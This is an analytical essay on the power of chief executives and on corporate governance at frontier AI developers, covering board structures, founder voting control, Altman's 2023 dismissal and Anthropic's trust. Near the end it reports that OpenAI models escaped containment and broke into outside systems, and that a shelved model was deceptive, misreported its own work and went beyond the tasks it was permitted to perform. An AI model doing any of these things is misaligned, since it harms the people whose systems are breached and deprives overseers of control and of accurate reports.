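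Even a well-qualified audit committee may achieve little under a powerful chief executive. In *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness*, Lisic, Neal and colleagues (2016) studied whether having financial experts on fully independent audit committees made a difference. They judged the committees by weaknesses in internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts, and measured the chief executive's power with an index of ten characteristics.

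Where the chief executive had little power, companies with more financial expertise on the audit committee had fewer weaknesses in their internal controls. This advantage shrank steadily as the chief executive's power increased, and eventually disappeared. The chief executive's involvement in choosing directors did not explain the pattern, so power must also affect directors already in place. According to Bedford and colleagues, Lisic's team argue that powerful chief executives use tactics such as withholding financial information. However, companies can report only the weaknesses someone finds, and a powerful chief executive might discourage people from looking. Some companies with ineffective committees would then appear to have good controls, which would make the committees harder to compare.

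These results limit what we can infer from the Sarbanes-Oxley study. Banerjee's team classified chief executives by confidence, and many of the overconfident ones were probably hired managers whom an independent board could overrule. Lisic's results suggest that the same reforms would restrain a dominant chief executive less, even if the company complied with every rule. Paredes, a legal scholar, argues that US boards, subordinates and judges continued to defer to chief executives after the Act. He thinks this deference can make chief executives overconfident, because hardly anyone seriously challenges them.

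### Lenders and credit ratings

Lenders can restrain a chief executive who has captured the board, because they decide separately whether to provide money and on what terms. Unlike shareholders, bondholders earn no more from a spectacular success than from a modest one, but they may lose money if a gamble fails. Brahma and Economou cite a 2010 study by Yixin Liu and Pornsit Jiraporn in which companies with powerful chief executives paid higher yields on their bonds, which suggests that investors see lending to such companies as riskier. But a higher yield doesn't prevent a company from borrowing, and a chief executive who expects a project to earn a fortune will be willing to pay it.

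Credit ratings, which are agencies' opinions of a borrower's ability to repay, can also affect acquisitions. In an article for the Belgian directors' institute GUBERNA, Shee Yee Khoo and colleagues report that overconfident chief executives increased acquisitions more than others did as their companies' ratings improved, but cut back when ratings reached high levels or an agency issued a negative outlook, a warning that it might lower the rating. Investors welcomed the acquisitions these executives made after such a warning, perhaps because the executives had become more selective.

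A credit rating is an unreliable restraint on a chief executive. Over part of the rating range, a better rating is associated with more acquisitions, and the researchers advise boards to be most vigilant when the company is strong. Losing a high rating may worry even a chief executive who dismisses colleagues' doubts, because it raises the cost of borrowing whether or not the agency is right. A downgrade matters less to a company with plenty of cash or with shareholders eager to invest more. A rating agency also judges only whether lenders will be repaid, so it has no reason to object to a danger that falls entirely on other people.

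### When restraint does harm

Boards can also prevent good decisions. Brahma and Economou warn that a powerful board with a weak chief executive may monitor so intensively that it holds back performance and risk-taking. In Goel and Thakor's model, some overconfidence increases a company's value because it offsets the caution of a chief executive who dislikes risk, so a board that removed all of it would leave the chief executive too cautious.

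Some boards seem to choose confident people deliberately. *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (Banerjee, Dai and colleagues, 2014) found that overconfident senior executives were more likely than others to become chief executive. Mature, low-risk companies that might need a new strategy tended to appoint them, and these companies then became more valuable and innovated more efficiently. If a board hires someone to change the company, vetoing the changes would defeat the purpose of the appointment.

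Close monitoring can also make a board's advice worse. A chief executive who tells directors about a problem gets better advice, but gives them more reason to interfere. Adams and Ferreira modelled this trade-off in 2007 and concluded that a friendlier board can sometimes serve shareholders better, because the chief executive tells it more. One possible response is to have different people do the advising and the monitoring, so that a chief executive can consult advisers without facing the people who hold the veto. The veto holders would then need their own sources of information, such as direct access to staff and outside experts.

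The right amount of restraint also depends on whose losses the directors count. Pathan found that banks whose boards represented shareholders' interests tended to take more risk. The screening example shows how directors can serve shareholders well and still give up a valuable check. Suppose 70 of the 100 proposals are sound, and each unsound project costs the company $1 million and outsiders another $4 million. The company earns $47.0 million without a veto and $42.1 million with an informed veto, so a board acting for shareholders would let the chief executive decide alone. After subtracting outsiders' losses, the total is $11.0 million without the veto and $31.3 million with it.

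## How much power do the heads of frontier AI developers hold?

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI control enough votes to choose the directors who supervise them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic answer to boards that neither controls alone, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind works for Alphabet, Google's parent company. But formal rights can be a poor guide to power. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within a week.

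The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Company and leader | Founder status and board role | Votes | Who can dismiss him | Body with a say over safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Altman | Co-founder; director but not chair | No direct shareholding at the 2025 restructuring | The board, whose members the OpenAI Foundation appoints | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic: Amodei | Co-founder; director, and his sister is chair | One of seven founders who jointly direct 50.1% of general votes | The board, most of whose members a trust elects | The trust; a board committee on safety and risk |
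| Google DeepMind: Hassabis | Co-founder of DeepMind; not on Alphabet's board | Alphabet's two founders together hold just over half | Alphabet's chief executive | Internal councils |
| Meta: Zuckerberg | Co-founder; chair | About 60% | The board, but he can replace its members | Internal review |
| xAI, part of SpaceX: Musk | Founder; chair | A majority | The board, but he can replace its members | No independent body publicly known |

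### Founders who can outvote everyone else

Meta has two main classes of shares, one with a single vote per share and one with ten. Zuckerberg holds nearly all the ten-vote shares, which give him about 60 per cent of the votes although he owns roughly 13 per cent of the company. Meta's directors could dismiss him, but he could then elect new directors who would reappoint him.

A proposal that Zuckerberg opposes will fail even if every other shareholder supports it. Meta for years resisted activist shareholders' attempts to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Most shareholder proposals fail, so the activists might also have lost at a company with one vote per share, but its board would have had more reason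 to listen to them.

Share structures with unequal votes have become much more common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Shares in technology companies that listed with unequal votes since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may have helped, but investors also accept unequal votes most readily from the companies they most want to own. These averages also don't show how widely the results varied.

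Musk founded xAI in 2023. SpaceX, his rocket company, took it over in early 2026, so xAI's managers now answer to SpaceX's board. SpaceX sold shares to the public that June, and The Straits Times describes the listing as having concentrated power with Musk. Regulatory filings from the years before the listing show that he held more than three quarters of SpaceX's votes. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, but it gave up that status within about a year.

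### A laboratory inside Alphabet

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. He reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, who is a hired manager without voting control. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of Alphabet's ten-vote shares and sit on its board. Neither has a majority of the votes alone, but together they can replace the directors, who can replace Pichai.

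Hassabis may therefore dominate his own laboratory and still lose an argument about when to release a model or how much to spend on computers. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks failed in 2021. Google DeepMind's safety review councils are made up of employees, so Alphabet's management can overrule them. Outsiders seldom know whether a decision came from Hassabis, Pichai or Google's two founders.

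### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity without shareholders. To raise more money for research, it set up subsidiaries that sold stakes to investors, who agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment. In October 2025 it replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent.

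The Foundation controls OpenAI Group regardless of the size of its stake, because it appoints all the directors and can remove them at any time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop the release of a model, under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The same terms require OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security.

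These rights are strong, but mostly the same people sit on both boards, so if the Foundation's directors removed the company's directors, they would largely be removing themselves. The terms gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the head of the safety committee, were not also directors of the company. The Foundation's board chooses its own new members. Altman sits on both boards, and at the restructuring he was the only OpenAI executive on either. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, chairs both.

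OpenAI is unlisted, so it does not have to publish the annual statement in which US listed companies disclose executives' pay and votes. In September, Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) reported in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that the company was delaying its listing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since said that it could be ready to list in 2027 (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*). Until it lists, outsiders may not learn whether Altman has received shares.

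### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

Investors in a start-up usually take seats on its board, which gives them a say in hiring and firing its managers, as Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, explain. OpenAI's investors had no such seats in November 2023. The charity's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Fan and Nguyen reconstruct what happened:

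- On 17 November the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman, who had not been at the meeting, as its chair. Brockman resigned as president the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
- On 18 November news organisations reported that the directors, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted both men back.
- On 19 November Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, replaced Murati.
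- On 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned.
- On 22 November Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which they said made it harder for them to do their job. Toner later gave the example that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. One of the former directors said that their aim in removing him had been to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission.

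The employees argued that the directors had damaged that mission. Their letter accused the board of lacking the competence to oversee the company, and they rejected the suggestion that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. A source quoted in the press described a conflict between Altman and Brockman, who favoured commercial products, and Sutskever and his allies, who prioritised the charitable mission.

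The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had lost trust in Altman but had not dismissed him over safety concerns, and his conduct did not require dismissal. Altman rejoined the board that month. The review is not conclusive, because OpenAI did not publish the full report and the directors who oversaw it had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back.

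Whoever was right, the old board could legally dismiss Altman but could not in practice run the company without him. It depended on employees who could all leave at once, and Microsoft, which supplied much of the money and computing power, had offered them jobs. Loyalty may not have been the only reason employees signed the letter, since many held stakes that would have lost much of their value if OpenAI had collapsed. Altman might also have lost to a board that had prepared its case and lined up a successor, whereas these directors dismissed him suddenly and barely explained why.

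### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It divides control between a trust and its founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special share, Class T, that lets them elect and remove most of the directors, currently four of seven, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

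The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant in late October. Its members then were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To remove him, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace those directors with others who would dismiss him.

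The founders hold another special share, Class F, through Founder LLC. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trustees do not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to cast the Class F votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so Amodei needs the support of at least three of the other six. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as ordinary shareholders' votes, Lichtenberg reports.

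Unlike Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares, Class F carries the same power however few ordinary shares the founders keep. Amodei owned about 245 million shares in September, just under 2 per cent of the company at the time of the listing. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, but this would hardly affect their control. Measuring Amodei's power by his shareholding would therefore miss most of it.

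The trust has no end date, but founder control ends if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days. Class F then disappears after a 450-day transition, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Control by seven people should moderate any one founder's errors, but less so if the founders tend to make the same ones. They may do so, because they left OpenAI together over a shared view of AI safety and have stayed together since. In the earlier averaging model, seven people with an equal say would produce 14 per cent of the variance of a single decision-maker if their errors were unrelated, and 83 per cent if the correlation between their errors were 0.8. The true correlation is unknown.

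The board also has closer ties to Amodei than its formal structure suggests. Its chair is his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Because he isn't the chair himself, a study that measured power by whether the chief executive also chairs the board would class him as weak. Daniela also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies whose boards another body controls, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains. Earlier US research found that companies appointed fewer independent directors when the chief executive took part in nominations. The trustees' right to choose four directors limits this risk at Anthropic, provided they look for candidates themselves rather than rely on the committee's suggestions.

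Vacancies can also affect the chief executive's power. In early October one of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left three directors elected by the trustees and three elected by shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the company's rules at the time let the chief executive decide tied votes. While the seat was empty, the trustees' directors could not outvote Amodei unless one of the other two shareholder-elected directors joined them.

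### Are the boards too weak or too independent?

Legal scholars have drawn opposite lessons from these arrangements. A chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, predicts that both OpenAI and Anthropic will come to put profit first. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why companies with dispersed shareholders lose their social aims:

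1. A bidder offers shareholders a high price, expecting to raise profits by doing something harmful, such as polluting more.
2. Many shareholders would prefer the company to stay clean, but each owns too few shares to affect the outcome. None feels responsible, so they sell.
3. Directors who want to keep their jobs foresee this, and adopt the harmful policy before a bidder can.

A founder can interrupt this process by taking power away from shareholders, for example with unequal votes or a board that elects its own members. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar. The chapter argues that this left them exposed to employees and technology partners, who also own stakes in future profits and whose skills and computers an AI company cannot easily replace. It calls these groups "superstakeholders". In 2023, they defeated OpenAI's board, which no shareholder could remove.

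The chapter also finds a gap in the supervision of Anthropic's trust. According to the company's lawyers, Anthropic and large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees for failing in their duties. Shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but they have little reason to sue over a dangerous product that the trustees allowed if it is profitable.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, of Harvard Law School, worry more about directors who use their independence. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarises their paper, *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*. Unilever, which bought the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, agreed to give it a largely self-electing board to protect its social mission. In 2021 that board decided to stop sales in territories under Israeli control. Lawsuits followed,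 US state pension funds sold Unilever shares, and Fried and Reiter think the dispute contributed to billions of dollars in lost market value. The board did not stop the sales either, because Unilever transferred the rights to sell the ice cream there to someone else.

Fried and Reiter think the attempt to remove Altman at OpenAI endangered the investors' money and weakened the cause the directors wanted to protect, since most of the directors lost their seats and several prominent safety researchers later left. They consider Anthropic less risky for investors because a large enough majority of them could reportedly remove the trust's powers, but they accept that this "kill switch" may also make the trustees less effective on safety.

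The two accounts give the same facts about 2023 but different explanations of what went wrong. The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that a board with a public mission was too weak to resist people who stood to profit, while Fried and Reiter argue that the board had too little reason to consider the losses its decision would impose on others. Which explanation is better depends partly on whether the directors had good grounds to dismiss Altman, which the public evidence does not settle. It also depends on whose losses count. Directors with a duty to protect the public must sometimes impose losses on investors, so a fall in the company's value does not by itself show that they acted badly. But Fried and Reiter are right that a failed intervention can leave the public worse protected than before.

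Anthropic's listing complicates both arguments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the filing to mean that the power to overrule the trust now belongs to the founders and employees acting together. Employees receive votes on certain matters through Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If this reading is correct, outside investors can no longer overrule the trust on their own, which weakens the protection that Fried and Reiter described. Anthropic's employees would also have a formal version of the power that OpenAI's employees exercised by threatening to resign. That supports the Harvard Law Review chapter's point about staff, although employees whose votes come from shares they have promised to give away have less to gain from profit than the chapter assumes.

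Neither analysis gives much attention to the possibility that Anthropic's founders become the strongest group. Whether four of the seven would ever vote against Amodei may matter more than the trustees or investors do.

Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board, which would leave the ownership of these companies unchanged. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's board already have one. Anthropic's consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows how a regulated industry tests dangerous products, but neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher. Research on audit committees suggests that even expert members may achieve little under a powerful chief executive, and nobody has tested whether safety committees do better.

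### Rating the five leaders

The ratings below, on Finkelstein's four sources of power, are rough judgements from public facts, and count voting control as ownership.

| Leader | Formal position | Ownership | Expertise | Prestige |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Amodei | Medium | Medium, because shared | High | High |
| Hassabis | Low at Alphabet, high in his laboratory | Low | High | High |
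| Zuckerberg | High | High | Medium | High |
| Musk | High | High | Medium | High |

Standard proxies for power would give some odd results. Meta and SpaceX have both had a separate president or chief operating officer for years, so Zuckerberg and Musk would score zero on the stricter version of duality that Adams's team used. Tenure, the usual proxy for expertise, would put them well ahead, since each has been at his company for more than 20 years, while Amodei has been at Anthropic for under six. But Amodei and Hassabis are AI researchers, and are probably harder for their colleagues to overrule on a technical question. The five hardly differ in prestige. Elite education, a common proxy for it, would rate Zuckerberg and Altman below Hassabis because they left university without a degree, but that has no bearing on their standing now.

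Altman's case shows that the scheme misses a source of power. Of the five, only Hassabis has a weaker formal claim to power, yet Altman is the only one who has returned after being dismissed. His strength in 2023 came from the employees and investors who would have left with him. Researchers could try to measure this by counting the senior staff and large contracts that depend on one person, but companies rarely disclose either.

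Outsiders do not know how often any of these five has lost an argument with colleagues or directors, which is the most important evidence of their power. OpenAI publishes less about its ownership than a listed company would, and Anthropic's trust agreement was not public in October 2026. At Google DeepMind, outsiders cannot tell how often Alphabet has overruled Hassabis. Zuckerberg and Musk are the easiest to rate because their votes are decisive, but outsiders cannot tell whether their deputies still argue with them.

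## What do the findings imply for frontier AI developers?

The research gives some reason to think that one person's control of a frontier AI developer makes severe harm to outsiders more likely. It does not show how much more likely, because no study has measured the safety of these companies. The argument has four premises:

1. Powerful founders lead several frontier AI developers, in an industry that leaves executives a lot of room for choice.
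2. Companies with powerful founders in such industries have more variable results than other companies.
3. Their safety varies more as well, not just their profits and share prices.
4. Severe harm comes from the worst outcomes, and the public does not gain enough from the best ones to make up for it.

If all four claims hold, concentrated power is dangerous even when powerful founders make decisions that are, on average, as good as anyone else's. Researchers have tested only the claim about variable results. The claim about safety is the most doubtful because it applies a finding about share prices to a quite different kind of outcome.

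### How a wider spread affects the worst outcomes

Adams and colleagues found that share returns were about 22 per cent more volatile at companies run by their founders. Suppose that AI developers' safety outcomes follow a normal distribution, and that a founder's control widens the spread by the same 22 per cent without changing the average. Suppose also that a catastrophe is any outcome at least three standard deviations below the average, using the standard deviation for developers not run by their founders. For a founder-run developer, the same threshold is only 2.46 standard deviations (3/1.22) below the average. Its chance of a catastrophe is then about 0.70 per cent instead of 0.13 per cent, roughly five times as high.

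This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the volatility of share returns does not measure safety. Nobody knows how widely safety varies among developers, or how far below average a developer's safety would have to fall to cause a catastrophe. The table shows how much the answer depends on what we assume about both.

| Assumptions | Ordinary company | Founder's company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
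| Catastrophe at 2 standard deviations, spread 22% wider | 2.3% | 5.1% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe at 3, spread 22% wider | 0.13% | 0.70% | 5.2 |
| Catastrophe at 4, spread 22% wider | 0.003% | 0.052% | 16 |
| Catastrophe at 3, spread 5% wider | 0.13% | 0.21% | 1.6 |
| Catastrophe at 3, spread 22% wider, founder's average 0.3 better | 0.13% | 0.34% | 2.5 |

The 5 per cent figure is close to the sole-insider effect that Adams's team found. The last row allows for founders being better on average. In the same data, the return on assets of founders' companies was 1.7 percentage points higher, or 0.3 of a standard deviation. Founders' average would have to be 0.66 of a standard deviation better to cancel the wider spread completely at three standard deviations.

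The effect could also be larger. In industries that give executives a lot of discretion, the founder effect on volatility was larger than in other industries by 31 per cent of the average company's volatility. A spread 31 per cent wider would raise the chance of a catastrophe at three standard deviations to 1.1 per cent, though the 31 per cent estimate comes from only 209 companies.

The normal curve may be wrong, because disasters are often more common than it predicts. If the chance of an outcome worse than *x* instead falls in proportion to 1/*x*³, a spread 22 per cent wider multiplies the chance of any extreme outcome by 1.22³, or about 1.8. Catastrophes would then be more likely at every company, and a founder's control would still raise the risk, but by less than the fivefold increase under the normal curve.

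### Do five unusual companies fit the pattern?

Adams's sample covered 336 large listed US companies in the 1990s, and founders ran about 30 of them at any one time. The five frontier developers differ from that sample and from one another, and only Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk can outvote all other shareholders. Adams and her co-authors caution that their study does not cover every form of power, and it did not measure the kind of support from staff and investors that Sam Altman had in November 2023.

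Five companies are too few to test directly whether founders make AI developers more variable. The general finding can still apply to these companies if the conditions that produce it are present. Those conditions are that a company faces important questions that analysis cannot settle and on which able people disagree, and that one person's answer prevails.

Evidence about AI safety can be so unclear that a cautious leader and a bold one could make opposite decisions in good faith from the same results. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in judging whether the company's models could help someone make a biological weapon. The models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high, and more powerful models come out before longer studies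 finish.

### From share prices to safety

A founder who takes risks with money may not take risks with safety. One founder might spend $100 billion on data centres on a hunch but still test every model for months, while another might spend carefully and skip the tests. The second company would be more dangerous, even though the first would probably have a more volatile share price.

A chief executive's attitude to financial risk may also affect safety. A leader who rushes a release for commercial reasons leaves less time for testing, and an overconfident leader may underestimate technical dangers as well as financial ones. But the research on harm outside companies is mixed. Banks with overconfident chief executives failed more often in crises, while European banks with powerful chief executives mostly became safer after mergers.

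The claim that the public gains too little from the best outcomes also needs qualifying, because people who own no shares in an AI developer could still benefit from a medicine that its models help to discover. However, if one developer is slow, a rival will probably offer something similar some months later, so the public loses only months of the benefit, while a severe accident could do permanent damage. This favours caution unless the delay puts a more reckless company in the lead, which is the objection Anthropic's leaders raise.

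### How much freedom do the leaders have?

Fast growth and heavy research spending usually give executives more discretion, and AI developers have both. But these companies also depend on investors, technology partners and employees, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these groups push AI companies towards profit. Their pressure can influence even a founder whom shareholders cannot remove.

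Competition also limits what chief executives can do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. Governments can also push companies to move faster. In February 2026, the US defence secretary gave Anthropic a deadline to open its technology to military use, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

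If these pressures left companies no choice, it would hardly matter who ran an AI developer, and the argument about powerful founders would fail. But the public would not necessarily be safer, because most of the pressures favour speed and could make the average outcome worse while narrowing the spread. In the illustration above, a company with the ordinary spread but an average half a standard deviation lower has a 0.62 per cent chance of a catastrophe, almost as high as the founder's 0.70 per cent.

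### The case for a secure founder

Slowing down is expensive, and a founder whom nobody can dismiss is better placed to accept the loss. If Zuckerberg delayed a model and Meta lost $10 billion in value, his 13 per cent stake would fall by about $1.3 billion, but he would keep his job. A hired chief executive might be dismissed for the same decision. A group of leaders might never agree to it, since each could point to rivals that were going ahead.

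Dispersing the chief executive's power among shareholders, investors and staff with large stakes in the company could make a developer less cautious. Some evidence supports this. Pathan found that US banks took more risk when their boards represented shareholders, and Gong's team found signs of caution in the acquisitions made by powerful chief executives.

But security only allows a founder to slow down. A founder who thinks the danger is exaggerated is equally free to ignore everyone who disagrees, and the public has no say in which kind of founder it gets. The argument is persuasive for a particular founder with sound judgement, but it gives no reason to expect the same of the next one.

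A company can keep most of the advantage by requiring both the chief executive and an independent committee to approve each model release. Either can then stop a release, so a founder who is chief executive keeps the power to slow down at great cost and loses only the power to go ahead over the committee's objections. This rule would do harm where a release protects people, for example by helping them fix weaknesses in their software before criminals find them, so the committee would also have to weigh the danger of delay.

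### What the developers decided in 2026

Several decisions in 2026 bear on whether powerful leaders are reckless or cautious. In most cases outsiders know who explained the decision but not who made it.

| Decision | Who is publicly linked to it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy | How directors voted, and whether the trustees objected |
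| Amodei calls for slower development (September) | Dario Amodei | Whether the board or the other founders agreed beforehand |
| Meta delays Muse (announced in September) | Mark Zuckerberg, who announced it | Who proposed the delay, and what the tests had found |
| OpenAI halts some training (September) | The company | Who ordered the halt, and who can end it |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, who explained it | Whether Altman, Jain or a board committee decided |

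Anthropic's pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards models would need at each level of capability. If the company could not put them in place in time, it would pause development and release. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote weakened this commitment. The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

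Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge but kept the safeguards already in place. Anthropic gave three reasons: its tests were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and future requirements would be very hard for one company to meet alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. He argued that a pause by one company could look like raising a false alarm while the evidence of danger remained unclear, but accepted that it might someday be the best option.

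This doesn't look like the decision of one dominant chief executive. Under an earlier version of the policy, the chief executive and a designated officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting Anthropic's trust. But Karnofsky is married to Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic objected that both men stood to gain financially from the company's listing.

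Another critic there argued that the pledge had never really bound the company, because its leaders could change the policy if they didn't think a pause was a good idea. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, according to its log of changes, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A pause now depends more openly on the judgement of its leaders. The averaging argument predicts more extreme decisions in this situation, although Anthropic has several leaders rather than one.

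In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the whole industry to slow down. Altman endorsed the idea a day later and Musk also supported it, according to Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026). The essay is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pledge, since the company had objected to slowing down alone. It also shows an advantage of concentrated power, since a few leaders who can speak for their companies may reach an agreement faster than several large boards could. However, those leaders can abandon the agreement just as fast unless something else holds them to it.

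Zuckerberg replied that each company could act on its own. He wrote that Meta had delayed Muse, its personal AI agent, for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking others to do the same. This is the clearest example of a secure founder accepting a delay, because Zuckerberg could have overruled anyone who wanted one. But the account is his own, and he gave it while arguing against a coordinated slowdown. He did not say how much the delay had cost.

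Zuckerberg also argued that companies already have good reasons to be careful, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said that users will reject AI systems that don't do what they want, and that companies whose models cause harm will face serious legal and financial consequences. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, similarly said that market pressure would hold companies accountable. These incentives work best when the person at risk is a customer, but an AI agent could break into the systems of a hospital that has never bought anything from the company. Legal liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay for more damage than it is worth.

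OpenAI's decisions followed a series of accidents. In July two of its models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another model gained access to an Australian health database. In September the company said it would pause training its top models on tasks that involve external tools, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Because the pause came after the harm, it shows OpenAI correcting a mistake more than avoiding one.

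On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, inaccurately described what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

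The decision had a downside for OpenAI, since the model was better than earlier ones at finishing demanding tasks without help, and the announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference. But OpenAI had added two other models to its range the week before and had more on the way, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A model that misreports its own work is also a worse product. A harder test would be whether a developer holds back a model that customers love but that endangers other people.

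The episode's implications for chief executive power depend on who made the decision, and the published accounts attribute it only to the company. If Jain's team stopped the release against Altman's wishes, other people at OpenAI can restrain its chief executive. If Altman made the decision himself, the episode supports the case for a strong leader who is free to be careful. If the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee used its right to block a release, formal controls worked.

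### Which governance measures does the evidence favour?

The evidence best supports binding independent approval, which means that a company cannot release a powerful model or begin its most dangerous training without the agreement of people the chief executive cannot overrule. In the studies described earlier, overconfident chief executives spent less once US boards became more independent, and powerful boards improved dominant chief executives' odds of success. The support is still only moderate because these studies measured financial outcomes rather than safety, and because audit committees achieved less as the chief executive's power grew.

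Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could, with relatively little burden, require the board's approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability. Version 3.0 requires approval from the board and the trust only when the company's decision to go ahead rests partly on how little its model adds to the existing danger. A broader rule would need protection from the company's leaders, who could otherwise repeal it when it became inconvenient. For example, the rule could require the trustees' consent for any change.

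The people who give approval also need some distance from management. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research on foundation-owned companies, where some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helped protect the foundation's purpose. OpenAI's foundation and company boards have mostly the same members, so this research is a reason to separate them further.

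One objection to strict rules is that they can distort the evidence that triggers them. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Any rule that depends on the company's own assessment has this weakness. That is a reason to have the assessment done by people who do not stand to lose from the result, and to give directors information that management has not filtered.

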